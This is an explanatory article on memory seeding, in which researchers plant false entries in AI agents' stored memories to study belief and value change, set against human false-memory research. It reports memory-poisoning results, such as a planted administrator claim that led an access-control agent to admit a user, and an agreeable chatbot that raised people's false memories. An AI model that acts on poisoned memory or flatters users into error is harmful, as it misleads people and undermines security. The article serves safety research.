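# What research on human false memories and coercive persuasion implies for seeding the memories of AI agents

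## What is memory seeding, and why look at research on people?

Memory seeding is an experimental method in which researchers write chosen entries, often false ones, into an AI agent's stored memory and observe how its behaviour changes. It applies to memory-bearing agents, which are AI systems that act over many sessions and read stored records of earlier ones. Researchers can use it to test whether an agent's values (roughly, what it favours when good things conflict) stay the same when its record of the past changes. Psychologists and psychiatrists have long studied something similar in people, by planting false memories in volunteers and by interviewing people who came out of brainwashing programmes and high-pressure religious groups. Whether their findings hold for agents depends first on how an agent's memory works.

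### How a memory-bearing agent works

The agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use doesn't change them. So the model itself retains nothing from one session to the next. Apart from its weights, it can draw only on its context, which is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. Agent memory mostly works by putting old text back into the context.

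Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for example, starts each session with a fresh context. The software loads instruction files that the user has written, plus the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever limit comes first, of an index of notes that the agent wrote during earlier sessions. Longer notes on single topics stay on disk until the agent opens them. All of this is plain text, so a user or an experimenter can change or delete any line. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, is similar. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a background process turns finished sessions into files of summaries and lasting entries, which the software loads into later sessions. When a memory store is too big to load whole, a search step picks out entries that match the current task by keyword or similarity of meaning.

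Many systems also rewrite their notes between sessions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes one such step, in which a model reads an existing store and up to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new store that merges duplicates, replaces stale entries and adds fresh conclusions. Rewriting keeps a store short, but *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that notes can grow less useful as experience accumulates. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems its notes came from, because each rewrite started from the previous one and small errors compounded. Forbidding rewriting in place recovered some of the loss, and doing so while also hiding the earlier notes from the rewriting model recovered about four times as much. An experimenter who plants an entry therefore can't assume that the agent will later read it as written.

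Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, give a notation for these steps that makes it easy to see what seeding touches. Call the store $M$. New material enters it, a consolidation step merges the new with the old, and a retrieval step $R$ picks out a piece of memory $m$ to suit the current observation $o$ and the task $Q$:

$$m = R(M, o, Q), \qquad a = \pi(o, m, Q)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning the model and its weights. Seeding changes $M$ but not $\pi$. If the seeded agent acts differently and everything else is equal, seeding changed the action through $m$.

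Memory seeding works on agent memory that is readable text, such as notes and records. Hu and colleagues call this token-level memory and distinguish it from parametric memory, which is stored in the weights, and latent memory, which consists of internal numerical states that the system carries forward. Researchers have also planted falsehoods in weights, where there is no line of text to delete. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes further training on synthetic documents that assert a false fact, and reports that consistent, direct documents worked best while realistic ones had little advantage.

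### One false entry, from start to finish

Suppose a used-car dealer has an agent that answers buyers' letters. The agent's notes contain forty genuine entries, and an experimenter adds one in the same style about something that never happened: "14 March. Told a buyer about a gearbox noise she hadn't asked about. She backed out, and the noise turned out to be nothing. Lesson: answer what buyers ask."

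In a later session, a buyer asks about the mileage and tyres of a hatchback. The dealer's file on the car mentions a noise from the gearbox. The search step retrieves the planted note along with two real ones and puts all three into the model's context. The planted note is written in the first person like the others, and the model has no other record of March to check it against. People in this position can at least try source monitoring, which means working out whether they saw, heard or imagined the thing they remember. The agent's only past is what its memory store contains, so the planted note is part of that past. The agent then writes a reply that either mentions the gearbox or leaves it out.

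A second copy of the agent, with the same weights and the same forty notes but without the planted one, gets the same letter. Model outputs vary from run to run, so the experimenter repeats each version, say a hundred times. If the unseeded copy mentions the gearbox in 94 runs and the seeded copy in 71, the planted note has lowered the agent's candour on this decision by 23 percentage points. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines this kind of shift as the change from $p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$ to $p(a \mid x, c)$, where $p$ is the probability of action $a$ in response to query $x$, first without and then with the accumulated context $c$. It also defines a parallel shift in the view the model states when asked. An experimenter needs both measures because an agent could keep praising candour while leaving out the gearbox.

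Researchers can copy an AI agent exactly, which psychologists cannot do with a human participant. They can therefore seed a memory in one copy and compare its reply with that of an unaltered copy. A third copy should get a harmless memory, because any extra note might affect the reply. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, used a control of this kind across 105 scenarios and eight models. They stored preferences such as impatience or thrift in memory, then measured how often the agent chose worse tool settings on tasks where those preferences were irrelevant. The rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with these memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones.

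A fourth copy could get the gearbox story as something that happened to another dealer's agent. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose this swap as a test of whether an agent treats a history as its own, but they report no results. The closest result is from La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*. They had eight small open models play a named character with a good, bad or neutral past and then make an unrelated moral choice. Attributing the same deeds to a different character weakened their effect in four of the models, but in three models the other character's deeds still shifted the choice. The history was in the prompt rather than a memory store, so the experiment only loosely matches memory seeding. Still, it suggests that some of the apparent effect of an agent's own past may be an effect that any morally coloured text nearby would have.

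### Why plant memories on purpose?

Researchers run such experiments because they worry that memory could change an agent's alignment, the fit between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that developers have a strong incentive to build agents that learn on the job, because a worker who can't form new memories is hard to employ. Herd expects such agents to store conclusions that affect their later actions. Most will be mundane, such as which folder a report belongs in, but a few will change how the agent applies its values, even if the wording of those values stays the same. In Herd's example, an agent concludes and records that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, so its training to be helpful and harmless to people now applies to them too. Developers would like to block this kind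 of learning, but it is hard to separate from the useful kind.

Herd admitted that the evidence was thin. It consisted of anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and about long conversations between models that drifted into radical statements. In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the relevant way. Claude Code and Codex now keep their own notes, so the question has become practical. Herd also pointed out that researchers could already test how beliefs and values evolve in simple text environments, without waiting for capable agents.

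Testing an agent only when it is new, with an empty memory store, isn't enough to show how it will behave once it has accumulated memories. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues object to assessing AI systems as frozen artefacts when memory lets their behaviour adapt after release. The direct remedy is to give agents real experience and watch them. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment of this kind, which compared agents' political attitudes after different types of work. But a year of varied work is slow to accumulate. With seeding, a researcher can write the year's notes in an afternoon and design them to push the agent as hard as possible in one direction.

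Seeding is appealing because it could give an upper bound on the true rate of value change under stated conditions. If strong, deliberate seeding moves an agent's values only a little, then ordinary experience, which nobody has aimed at those values, may move them less. So far this is an intuition, and Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives one reason for caution, which is that an invented memory bank may lack the long history of selection that shapes a real one.

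### Two bodies of research on people

Since the 1970s, experimental psychologists have been changing what people report about the past. In the most common design, participants watch an event, later come across a wrong detail about it, and then take a memory test. Some of them report the wrong detail, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In implantation studies, the experimenter suggests a whole invented event from the participant's past, often over several interviews. In choice blindness studies, the experimenter secretly swaps a choice the participant has made and checks whether the participant notices. All of these designs resemble memory seeding in form, since the experimenter writes the falsehood, knows the truth and can usually include a control group. However, most of these studies measure what people remember, and far fewer measure what people go on to value.

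The second literature began with studies of thought reform, the Chinese Communist programme of confession and re-education of the late 1940s and 1950s. Western psychiatrists and psychologists interviewed civilians and prisoners of war after their release. One of them, Edgar Schein, used the term "coercive persuasion" for the persuasion of people who cannot leave. Later studies looked at secret drug experiments and at recruitment into new religious movements. The central question in this literature is whether people's values changed, because captors and recruiters were trying to change them. But the evidence is much harder to interpret. Isolation, exhaustion, fear and group pressure tended to occur together, and most studies had no control group, so it is difficult to tell what effect each had.

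### Four outcomes that look alike

Results from either field, and from agents, are easy to read too much into because four different outcomes can look the same to an observer.

An agent may simply accept a fact, as when the dealer's agent takes it as true that a warning lost a sale in March. In a person this would be a false belief, which doesn't require a sense of remembering. False facts can do a lot of damage even when values don't change. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, built an agent that controls access to a system and gave it a stored claim that a user named Alice was an administrator. The agent let her in, which was reasonable given what its memory contained.

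A false memory in a person is an experience of remembering something that did not happen, and reporting it is a further step. In an agent, the term covers only a stored or reported record, and reporting is hardly a separate step. If someone asks the dealer's agent about March and it recounts the lost sale, it has done roughly what a person does when reading aloud from a diary. An agent's rate of repeating seeded events therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the success rates in human implantation studies.

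Compliance means doing what is demanded while the pressure lasts, without coming to believe in it. A prisoner who signs a confession and disowns it after release has complied. The dealer's agent may likewise treat "answer what buyers ask" as an instruction from its employer. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results. A stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. But an agent can follow a user's recorded preference without changing its own standard for a good source.

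A changed value is the outcome that matters most here and the hardest to establish. In people the usual sign is conversion, a change of conviction that remains after the pressure ends. That test works badly on an agent with fixed weights, because deleting the seeded entry turns the agent back into the unseeded copy, unless it has meanwhile written new notes under the entry's influence. A better sign is probably breadth, such as whether the gearbox note also makes the agent less candid about a customer's privacy or its own mistakes. Yoshizawa and Kanai suggest a demanding version of this test, in which the experimenter changes a commitment in the agent's memory and then looks at new choices where no current instruction mentions the commitment and honouring it means giving something up.

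### When does a human finding carry over?

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of an agent's memory into phases that run from writing to forgetting, and they draw partly on an analogy with human memory. Analogies of this kind come easily because the vocabulary is shared, but the machinery under the words may have little in common. Three questions help to decide whether a particular finding transfers:

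1. Which step in the process produces the finding in people?
2. Does an agent have a step that does the same work?
3. Has anyone tested it in agents?

People often keep a claim after forgetting where they heard it and how doubtful it sounded, so a rumour can come to be remembered as fact. Something similar can happen in an AI agent when a model compresses old conversations, because it may drop the qualifications. Kwon tested this by giving two memory products a passing remark about Alice's promotion. Both rewrote it as an unqualified record of administrator status every time, whereas a store that kept the original words never did.

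So the finding broadly carries over, but the details differ. The source of a claim had little effect on Kwon's agents, which ran on models that newer ones have since replaced. A forged "system of record" label worked no better than the bare claim, and in four of the five models, attributing the claim to a user made almost no difference. The confidence of the wording mattered more. Adding "probably" cut the rate of wrongful access from 0.81 to between zero and 0.40, depending on the model, though in most models "reportedly" had much the same effect as a flat statement.

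Other findings fail on the second question. Hunger and lack of sleep may have worn down a prisoner's resistance, but an agent that only processes text can't be hungry or tired. Group pressure is harder to judge, because a person may give in for fear of exclusion, while an agent may give in because its training rewarded agreement. The behaviour would be the same but the process behind it would differ, so there would be no reason to expect the human figures for dosage or durability to apply.

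## What do wrong details added later do to memory?

The misinformation effect is the human finding that most resembles memory seeding. Psychologists have studied it for fifty years and still disagree about what happens to the original memory. If an agent keeps its memory as text, a researcher can read the file to see what happened to the original.

### Broken glass and a stop sign

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other guessed 40.8 miles per hour on average, and those who read "contacted" guessed 31.8. The students were poor judges of speed, estimating 37.7 miles per hour for a crash staged at 20, so the verb might have shifted an uncertain guess without changing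 the memory.

Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to separate the two. They showed 150 students one film, then asked 50 of them the question with "smashed", 50 the question with "hit", and 50 no question about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the rest. Students who had guessed a higher speed were more likely to report glass, which explains part of the gap. But among students with similar guesses, "smashed" still raised the rate by about 12 percentage points. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they hear later merge into one memory, and that people then can't tell the sources apart. Even so, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said they had seen no glass.

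*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) tested a detail that contradicted the scene, rather than adding to it as broken glass does. In its best-known experiment, 195 students saw 30 slides of a red Datsun stopping at a sign and then knocking down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw a yield sign, and the rest saw a stop sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned a sign in passing. For 100 students, the question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, everyone saw two slides and picked the one from the original series. Students who had read about the right sign were correct 75% of the time, and misled students 41%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

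Wrong details misled more students when they came later. In a further experiment with 648 students, 46% of misled students chose correctly if they read about the wrong sign right after the slides, but only 31.5% did if they read about it just before the test. Students who read nothing about a sign were only guessing within two days, so by then they had little memory of the real sign to contradict a late suggestion.

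The misinformation effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants and finds an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations. Because the results vary so widely, the paper suggests treating the effect as a group of related phenomena.

### What happened to the original memory?

A student who saw a stop sign but picks the yield sign may have lost the stop sign from memory, may never have noticed it, or may remember it but answer to match the questionnaire.

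To test whether participants were just going along with the questionnaire, Loftus and colleagues explained the design at the end and asked them what they had seen and what the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled participants who had picked the wrong slide, only two correctly distinguished the two. To see whether people noticed the sign at all, the researchers had another group fill in a diagram of the scene. When the diagram drew attention to the junction, a little over half put in the right sign. The researchers conceded that they couldn't tell whether the wrong sign had replaced the right one in memory or was competing with it.

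In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that this kind of test can produce the effect even if the wrong detail damages nobody's memory. One of their details was a hammer that a later text called a screwdriver. Suppose 100 people see the hammer and 40 remember it. If they read no misleading text, the other 60 guess between hammer and screwdriver, 30 of them guess right, and 70 people in total answer correctly. If the text does mention a screwdriver, 40 of those 60 might remember reading about it and pick it. The last 20 guess, 10 of them guess right, and 50 people in total answer correctly. The number of correct answers falls by 20 even though everyone who remembered the hammer still does.

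McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test replaced the screwdriver with something new, such as a wrench. Anyone who has forgotten the hammer must now guess, misled or not, so both groups should score 70 if the misleading text erased no memories. If it erased the memory of the hammer for half of the people who had it, the misled group should score only 60. They found almost no difference between the groups, which is strong evidence against wholesale overwriting, but the wrong detail may still affect memory. In later work with the modified test, misled people were as accurate as the others but slower to answer, which suggests some interference.

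Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, offered an account in which both details can survive. Memories don't come with a reliable label of origin. People infer where a memory came from, using clues such as how much visual detail it has and whether it fits with what else they know. Someone who pictures a yield sign while reading a question may later take the picture for something seen on a slide. The accounts lead to different predictions:

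| Account | Original memory | Choice of hammer or wrench | Asked where each detail came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Lost or altered | Misled people do worse | They still claim to have seen the wrong detail |
| Filling a gap | Never formed, or forgotten anyway | No difference | They say they only read it |
| Source confusion | Still there, beside the wrong detail | Little or no difference | Errors fall, but some remain |

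Only two of the 17 people sorted out which sign was which, fewer than the source account would suggest. But the group was tiny, and its members had already committed to an answer.

In *The misinformation effect*, a replication co-authored by Elizabeth Loftus, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) showed people a car accident made in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and later gave them statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the right sign less often. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when participants had four options and could bet points on their answers, so going along with the experimenter explains only part of it. The effect vanished when the misleading material came before the accident. That counts against the idea that people report the wrong detail simply because it is more active in memory, and favours the idea that it overwrites or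 blocks the original, although the reversed order may have had effects of its own.

### A chatbot as the questioner

Misleading questions distort human witnesses' memories when a machine asks them, and they do so more if the machine is agreeable. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One mentioned a camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. Some participants answered on a form, some answered to a chatbot with a fixed script, and some answered to a chatbot built on a language model, which had instructions to agree with each answer and elaborate on it.

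On a memory test straight afterwards, people who had seen no misleading questions gave false answers on 10.8% of the five critical items. The rate was 21.6% after the form, 26.8% after the scripted chatbot and 36.4% after the agreeable one. These are shares of answers, not of witnesses. The two chatbots asked identical questions, which suggests that the roughly ten-point difference between them came from the agreement and praise. A week later, the rate was almost unchanged for the agreeable chatbot, at 36.8%, but had risen to 20.4% for people who had seen no misleading questions. The gap narrowed from about 26 points to 16 because this comparison group had made new errors without being misled.

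### The missing word

People can also produce a false memory when nobody has told them anything false. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read lists of 12 words to 36 students. Every word on one list, including "bed", "rest" and "awake", related to "sleep", which was not on the list. Right after hearing each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered and were told not to guess. They wrote down the missing word, such as "sleep", for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. On a recognition test, they accepted 84% of the missing words and 86% of the real ones, but only 2% of unrelated words.

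In a second experiment with longer lists, false recall rose to 55%. The students also said whether they could relive hearing each word they accepted or simply knew it had been there. For lists they had already tried to recall, they claimed to relive hearing 72% of the absent words they accepted, the same share as for words that had been on the lists. One student noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of an absent word, and she never falsely recalled one.

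Roediger and McDermott proposed that hearing "bed" and "awake" activates "sleep" in a person's network of associations, perhaps without the person noticing. Later the person mistakes this activation for a memory of hearing the word, an error of source monitoring. James Deese's 1959 results support this explanation. The more readily a list's words brought the missing word to mind in one group of people, the more often another group falsely recalled it, with a correlation of 0.87.

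### Ten nights of rewriting

A language model hardly forgets a text while it is in its context. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. The people could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat twenty. Telling the models to imitate human forgetting made little difference on most tasks. Scores became more human-like when a model had to compress the material into four notes and then answer from the notes alone. Agents that rewrite their own memory routinely compress it in a similar way, and wrong details can enter when they do.

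In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested what gets through to an agent's memory. The aim was to check the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's hypothesis that dreams distort the day's experience so that the brain doesn't learn it too literally. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and went through ten simulated days of conversation. Each day held about 130,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly what an American reads or hears in a day. Every night the model read the day's transcript and updated a list of notes, and the next morning it had only the notes. A size limit on the notes kept the agent from storing everything.

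Before each rewrite, Zou's software corrupted 5, 10, 20 or 40% of the turns, a turn being one message from the user or the assistant. In some runs it put in plausible wrong details. A question about which US state produces the most peaches, for instance, became one about cherries. In these runs it also replaced some turns whole with a message by the same speaker from an earlier day. In other runs it used random text, either replacing a turn with a passage of *Moby-Dick* or scattering words from the novel through it. Zou ran every condition on the same three conversation histories and asked 84 answerable questions about each history after the tenth night. The table gives the average percentage answered correctly:

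| Share of turns corrupted | Plausible wrong details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 5% | 76 | 78 |
| 10% | 71 | 77 |
| 20% | 69 | 70 |
| 40% | 60 | 76 |

With only three histories, differences of a few points mean little, and the dips at 20% are within the normal variation. The result is clearer at 40%, where wrong details lowered the score by 17 points, give or take 5, and random text lowered it by 0, give or take 2. Random text affected 40% of the turns that contained an answer and wrong details affected 37%, so missing the relevant passages does not explain the random text's lack of effect.

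The notes show why the two differed. After nine nights of random text at the 40% level, the store from one run contained 112 notes flagging material as corrupted and no lines from *Moby-Dick*, although the prompt had not mentioned corruption. A store from the matching run with wrong details contained one such flag. People also resist obvious falsehoods. Loftus found in 1979 that participants did not accept a blatantly contradictory detail, a finding that O'Donnell and Chan (2025) revisit in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*

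The closest match to the road-sign experiment is a subset of Zou's questions whose answers appeared in several turns of the transcript, where the software had corrupted some of those turns and left at least one intact. With random text at the 40% level, the agent got 79% of these questions right. With wrong details it got 40%, compared with 75% when nothing was corrupted. So the model often stored the wrong version even though the transcript also contained the correct one. The similarity to the road-sign figures of 41% and 75% is a coincidence. The students were choosing between two slides, so a guess was right half the time, while a guess at one of Zou's open questions would rarely be right.

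For an agent of this kind, the dispute about mechanism has a fairly plain answer, which is overwriting. The right and wrong versions both exist in the evening, but the rewrite keeps only one of them, and the transcript is gone by morning. A researcher can confirm this by comparing the files. The timing of the damage also fits, since accuracy fell between evening and morning, by 8 points after a clean rewrite and by 21 points when 40% of turns had wrong details.

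The human result on timing depends on the original memory fading, so it has no obvious counterpart in AI agents. Recall from Zou's uncorrupted notes showed no downward trend between one night and ten.

Zou also tested whether the agent acted on what it had learned. Each history contained 12 facts that should change how an assistant helps, such as that the user never has more than about 15 minutes at a time. On new tasks unlike the original conversations, the agent acted on 53% of these facts after clean rewrites and on 36 to 44% after corrupted ones. Results varied too much across the three histories to establish that the drop was real, but there was no sign of the benefit that Hoel's hypothesis predicts.

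### When the model already knows the answer

Zou asked about users' private details, which the model could not have learned in training. False entries have less effect when they contradict what a model has already learned. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, stored false information in an agent's memory and then asked the agent multiple-choice questions about machine learning, cybersecurity and computer networks. Across four models, about 8% of answers changed (82 of 1,064).

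That average covers large differences between models. GPT-5.4 mini changed no answers in two of the subjects and 0.91% in the third. GPT-4o mini changed between 1 and 3%, Gemma2-9B between 5 and 10%, and Phi3-14B between 17 and 34%. The models rank in the same order on accuracy before any tampering, from 93% correct for GPT-5.4 mini down to 73% for Phi3-14B. The better models may have had more knowledge to set against the false entry, or they may be better at doubting their notes in general. The first seems more likely, because Zou's much stronger model readily stored plausible falsehoods when it had no knowledge to check them against. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. Sakib and Das also counted every changed answer, including any that changed for the better.

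If a model's protection comes from its knowledge, an agent should accept seeded entries about its own past more readily than most others. The used-car dealer's agent may know from training what a noisy gearbox usually means, but its training can't have included what a buyer said on 14 March.

### Can an agent remember a word that nobody wrote?

Zou also gave the agent lists of related words, such as "bed", that left out an associated word, such as "sleep". The agent never claimed in any condition that the missing word had been on the list. Zou's explanation is that the agent cannot read back a word that was never written into its notes. In a person, the related words activate "sleep" while the list is being learned. An agent's model presumably links "bed" with "sleep" too, but that link does not add "sleep" to the list saved in the file.

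The evidence from other models is mixed. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) had GPT-4.1 study 120 words from eight such lists and then judge which words it had seen. It recognised every studied word and accepted 11.4% of the missing words, against 5.3% of other words that were not on the lists. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every missing word. Cao and colleagues describe the GPT-4.1 result as consistent with the human illusion. The effect is in the same direction but much smaller, with a gap of 6 points against 82 for the students, who accepted 84% of missing words and 2% of unrelated ones.

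Zou's lists may also have been too weak to produce many false memories, which could explain part of the null result. In trial runs, the model could name the missing words of the classic lists, so it may have recognised the test, as one of the students did. Zou therefore built new lists from published word associations, but does not report testing them on people. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott compared 36 lists made the same way and found that they differed greatly in how often they produced false memories. The explanation about reading would still hold if Zou's lists were strong.

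A model can still misread information in its context. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 long lists that paired made-up objects with places, then tested it on real pairs and on false ones that recombined the same items. It accepted at least 97% of the real pairs however many places went with each object. It also accepted 17% of the false pairs when each object had one place, and 52.5% when each had twenty. False acceptances also rose as the test went on and the context grew longer. Claude Opus 5.5 got 96 to 100% right on Zou's version of this task, so newer models may be less prone to the error, or that version may have been too easy. An agent with hundreds of overlapping notes could still connect a real gearbox noise with the wrong hatchback, even if nobody had planted a false detail.

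### What if training wrote the memories?

All of these agents kept their memories as text. Their memory would probably work more like a person's if further training put each day's events into the model's weights, which already hold the associations between words. Training a model on a list containing "bed", "rest" and "awake" would adjust some of the same weights that connect those words to "sleep", and the model might then include "sleep" when recalling the list. This is a guess based on the mechanism that Roediger and McDermott proposed for people.

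Random text might also do more harm in ordinary training. Zou's model could leave *Moby-Dick* out because it read the corrupted transcript before selecting what to write down. Ordinary training has no such step and adjusts the weights towards whatever text it receives. Zou plans to test this by training a small open model each night on the clean or the corrupted transcript.

Researchers could also no longer look up whether the true version is still there. They would have to infer this from the model's answers, and could sensibly start with a version of McCloskey and Zaragoza's test. If training had changed a remembered hammer into a screwdriver, they could ask the model to choose between the hammer and a wrench.

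## How many people can be made to remember an event that never happened?

Participants in misinformation studies saw the accident or robbery they are asked about, but in implantation studies, researchers suggest a whole childhood event that never took place. Across implantation studies, about 30% of adults give an account that trained readers classify as a false memory. Fewer seem to say outright that they remember the event, and many believe it happened without remembering it. Published rates run from 0 to 70%, and much of the argument about them is over what counts as a false memory.

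### Lost in the mall

Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell set the pattern in 1995 with 24 students. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, describe the procedure:

1. A parent or adult sibling supplied three true stories from the student's early childhood and confirmed that the student had not got lost in a mall at about the age of five.
2. The relative also said where the family used to shop and who usually came along. The researchers used these details to write a fourth, false story, in which the child got lost for a long time and cried until an elderly woman came to help.
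3. The student received all four stories in a booklet and wrote down what they remembered of each, or that they didn't remember it.
4. An interviewer asked for more detail one to two weeks later, and again one to two weeks after that.
5. The interviewer revealed that one story was false and asked the student to pick it out.

Loftus and Pickrell judged that six of the 24 students, or 25%, had a full or partial false memory of getting lost. With so few people, the result is consistent with a true rate of about 12 to 45%. They presented the study as proof that false memories can be implanted and said they couldn't estimate how often this would happen.

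Many later studies added guided imagery, in which the interviewer asks the participant to picture the place, the people and what happened next. Drouin and colleagues describe an influential account of why this might work. In this account, the participant first accepts that the event could have happened, which is easier when the story seems to come from a parent. The participant then builds a scene or story around the event and finally mistakes it for a memory. This last step is a source-monitoring error, like mistaking an imagined yield sign for one seen on a slide.

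### One rule for eight studies

For a long time nobody could sensibly average the results, because researchers defined false memories differently. One team counted people who rated themselves as remembering even a little of the event, while another required them to claim to remember it and give at least two specific details. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, addressed this by collecting the original transcripts of 423 participants' final interviews and having trained raters score them all the same way.

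The raters used seven criteria: whether the participant claimed to remember the event, accepted the suggested details, added new ones, described mental images, told a coherent story, expressed emotion, and, at the end, denied any memory of the event.

Only four of the seven criteria decided the final category. To count as having a false memory, a participant had to accept the suggestion at least moderately, add some detail, describe some imagery and not deny remembering. A memory was classed as full rather than partial if the detail and imagery were richer, and as "robust" if the participant also accepted the suggestion completely. Scoboria and colleagues left the words "I remember" out of the rule because people may say them just to go along with the interviewer.

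| Category | Share of the 423 participants |
|---|---|
| Robust false memory | 11.1% |
| Full false memory | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | 8.5% |
| Accepted the event to some degree, without a memory | 23.0% |
| Gave a vivid account but denied remembering | 10.4% |
| Neither accepted nor remembered it | 36.2% |

The first three rows add up to the headline figure of 30.4%. The rate can be higher than this, because the pooled data include control conditions and others that researchers expected to produce few false memories.

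The rate was higher, at 46.1%, among the 89 participants whose researchers had combined three features, compared with 26.3% for everyone else. The false story contained personal details such as the name of a real teacher, the interviewer encouraged the participant to imagine the event, and there was no doctored photograph of it. Leaving out the photograph may help because a photograph fixes what the scene looked like, leaving less to the imagination. The comparison is loose because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the combined procedure and the studies differed in other ways.

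In two of the studies, 116 participants rated how firmly they believed the event had happened, on a scale from 1 to 8. The average was 4.7, and 28% gave the highest rating. Ratings did not differ reliably between the memory categories, so people with no sign of a false memory were about as convinced that the event had happened as people with a vivid one.

### Why do published rates vary so much?

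Scoboria and colleagues give a range of 0 to 65% for the rate of false memories in published studies of healthy young adults. Some of the spread comes from the choice of false event. In the study with a rate of 0%, the event was an enema, which participants were likely to find implausible, while in the study with a rate of 65%, it was a school prank, putting slime in a teacher's desk. Scoboria and colleagues suspect that the persuasiveness of the interviewer matters too. In the 0% study, a sibling did the interviewing instead of a trained researcher.

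The reported rate may depend just as much on how researchers define a false memory. In one study that Drouin and colleagues review, researchers suggested to 77 students that they had experienced a serious event, such as an animal attack. By the third interview, 26% had a complete false memory and another 30% had a partial one, so the rate is either 26% or 56%, depending on whether partial memories count. Small samples also make the rates noisy, as several of the best-known studies had only 20 or so participants.

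### 35% or 4%?

In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the 1995 study in Ireland with 123 participants, after publishing their plans. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought they might really have got lost in a shopping centre. By the second interview, coders found a false memory in 35% of participants (8% full, 27% partial), up from 15% in the booklets. The 35% rate was just within the range of 15 to 35% that the team had said beforehand would count as a successful replication.

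Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants themselves whether they remembered getting lost. Only 14% said they did, but another 52% believed that it had happened. When the interviewer revealed that one of the four stories was invented, 85% identified it. Some may have done so by elimination, because many of the true stories seemed to be ones their families often told. Mock jurors reported false memories more often than the participants did. When 1,006 of them read extracts from the interviews, they judged that the speaker remembered the false event in 39% of cases.

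The team made its transcripts public. In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), the psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin checked the 43 that had counted as false memories for six core details of the suggested story: the child's age, getting lost for a long time, crying, the particular shop, the elderly woman and the reunion with the family. Nobody recalled all six. People with a full false memory recalled 2.7 on average, and people with a partial one about 1.1. Getting lost was missing from 20% of the full memories and 58% of the partial ones.

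About half of the 43 also described something similar that may really have happened to them. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin quote one participant who didn't really remember the suggested event but added that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence". Andrews and Brewin then excluded people with such experiences, required core details and considered the participants' own judgements. That left five people, or 4% of the sample.

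Their argument is most convincing for partial memories. Someone who recalls a kind old lady but not getting lost has hardly remembered getting lost, and it is strange to count people as having a memory they say they don't have.

Kimberley Wade, Elizabeth Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). Their best argument is that people reconstruct the past when they remember it, so we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real ones. A woman who once got lost on a beach may use that experience to build the scene in the shop. Excluding her for that reason would throw out a case where the suggestion worked. They add that even a low rate can matter in practice.

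Murphy and Ciara Greene also replied, in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?* (2025). As Drouin and colleagues summarise the reply, Murphy and Greene object that counting details gives the name of the shop as much weight as getting lost. It also penalises people for omitting things few would mention in conversation. For example, nobody with a full false memory mentioned being five at the time.

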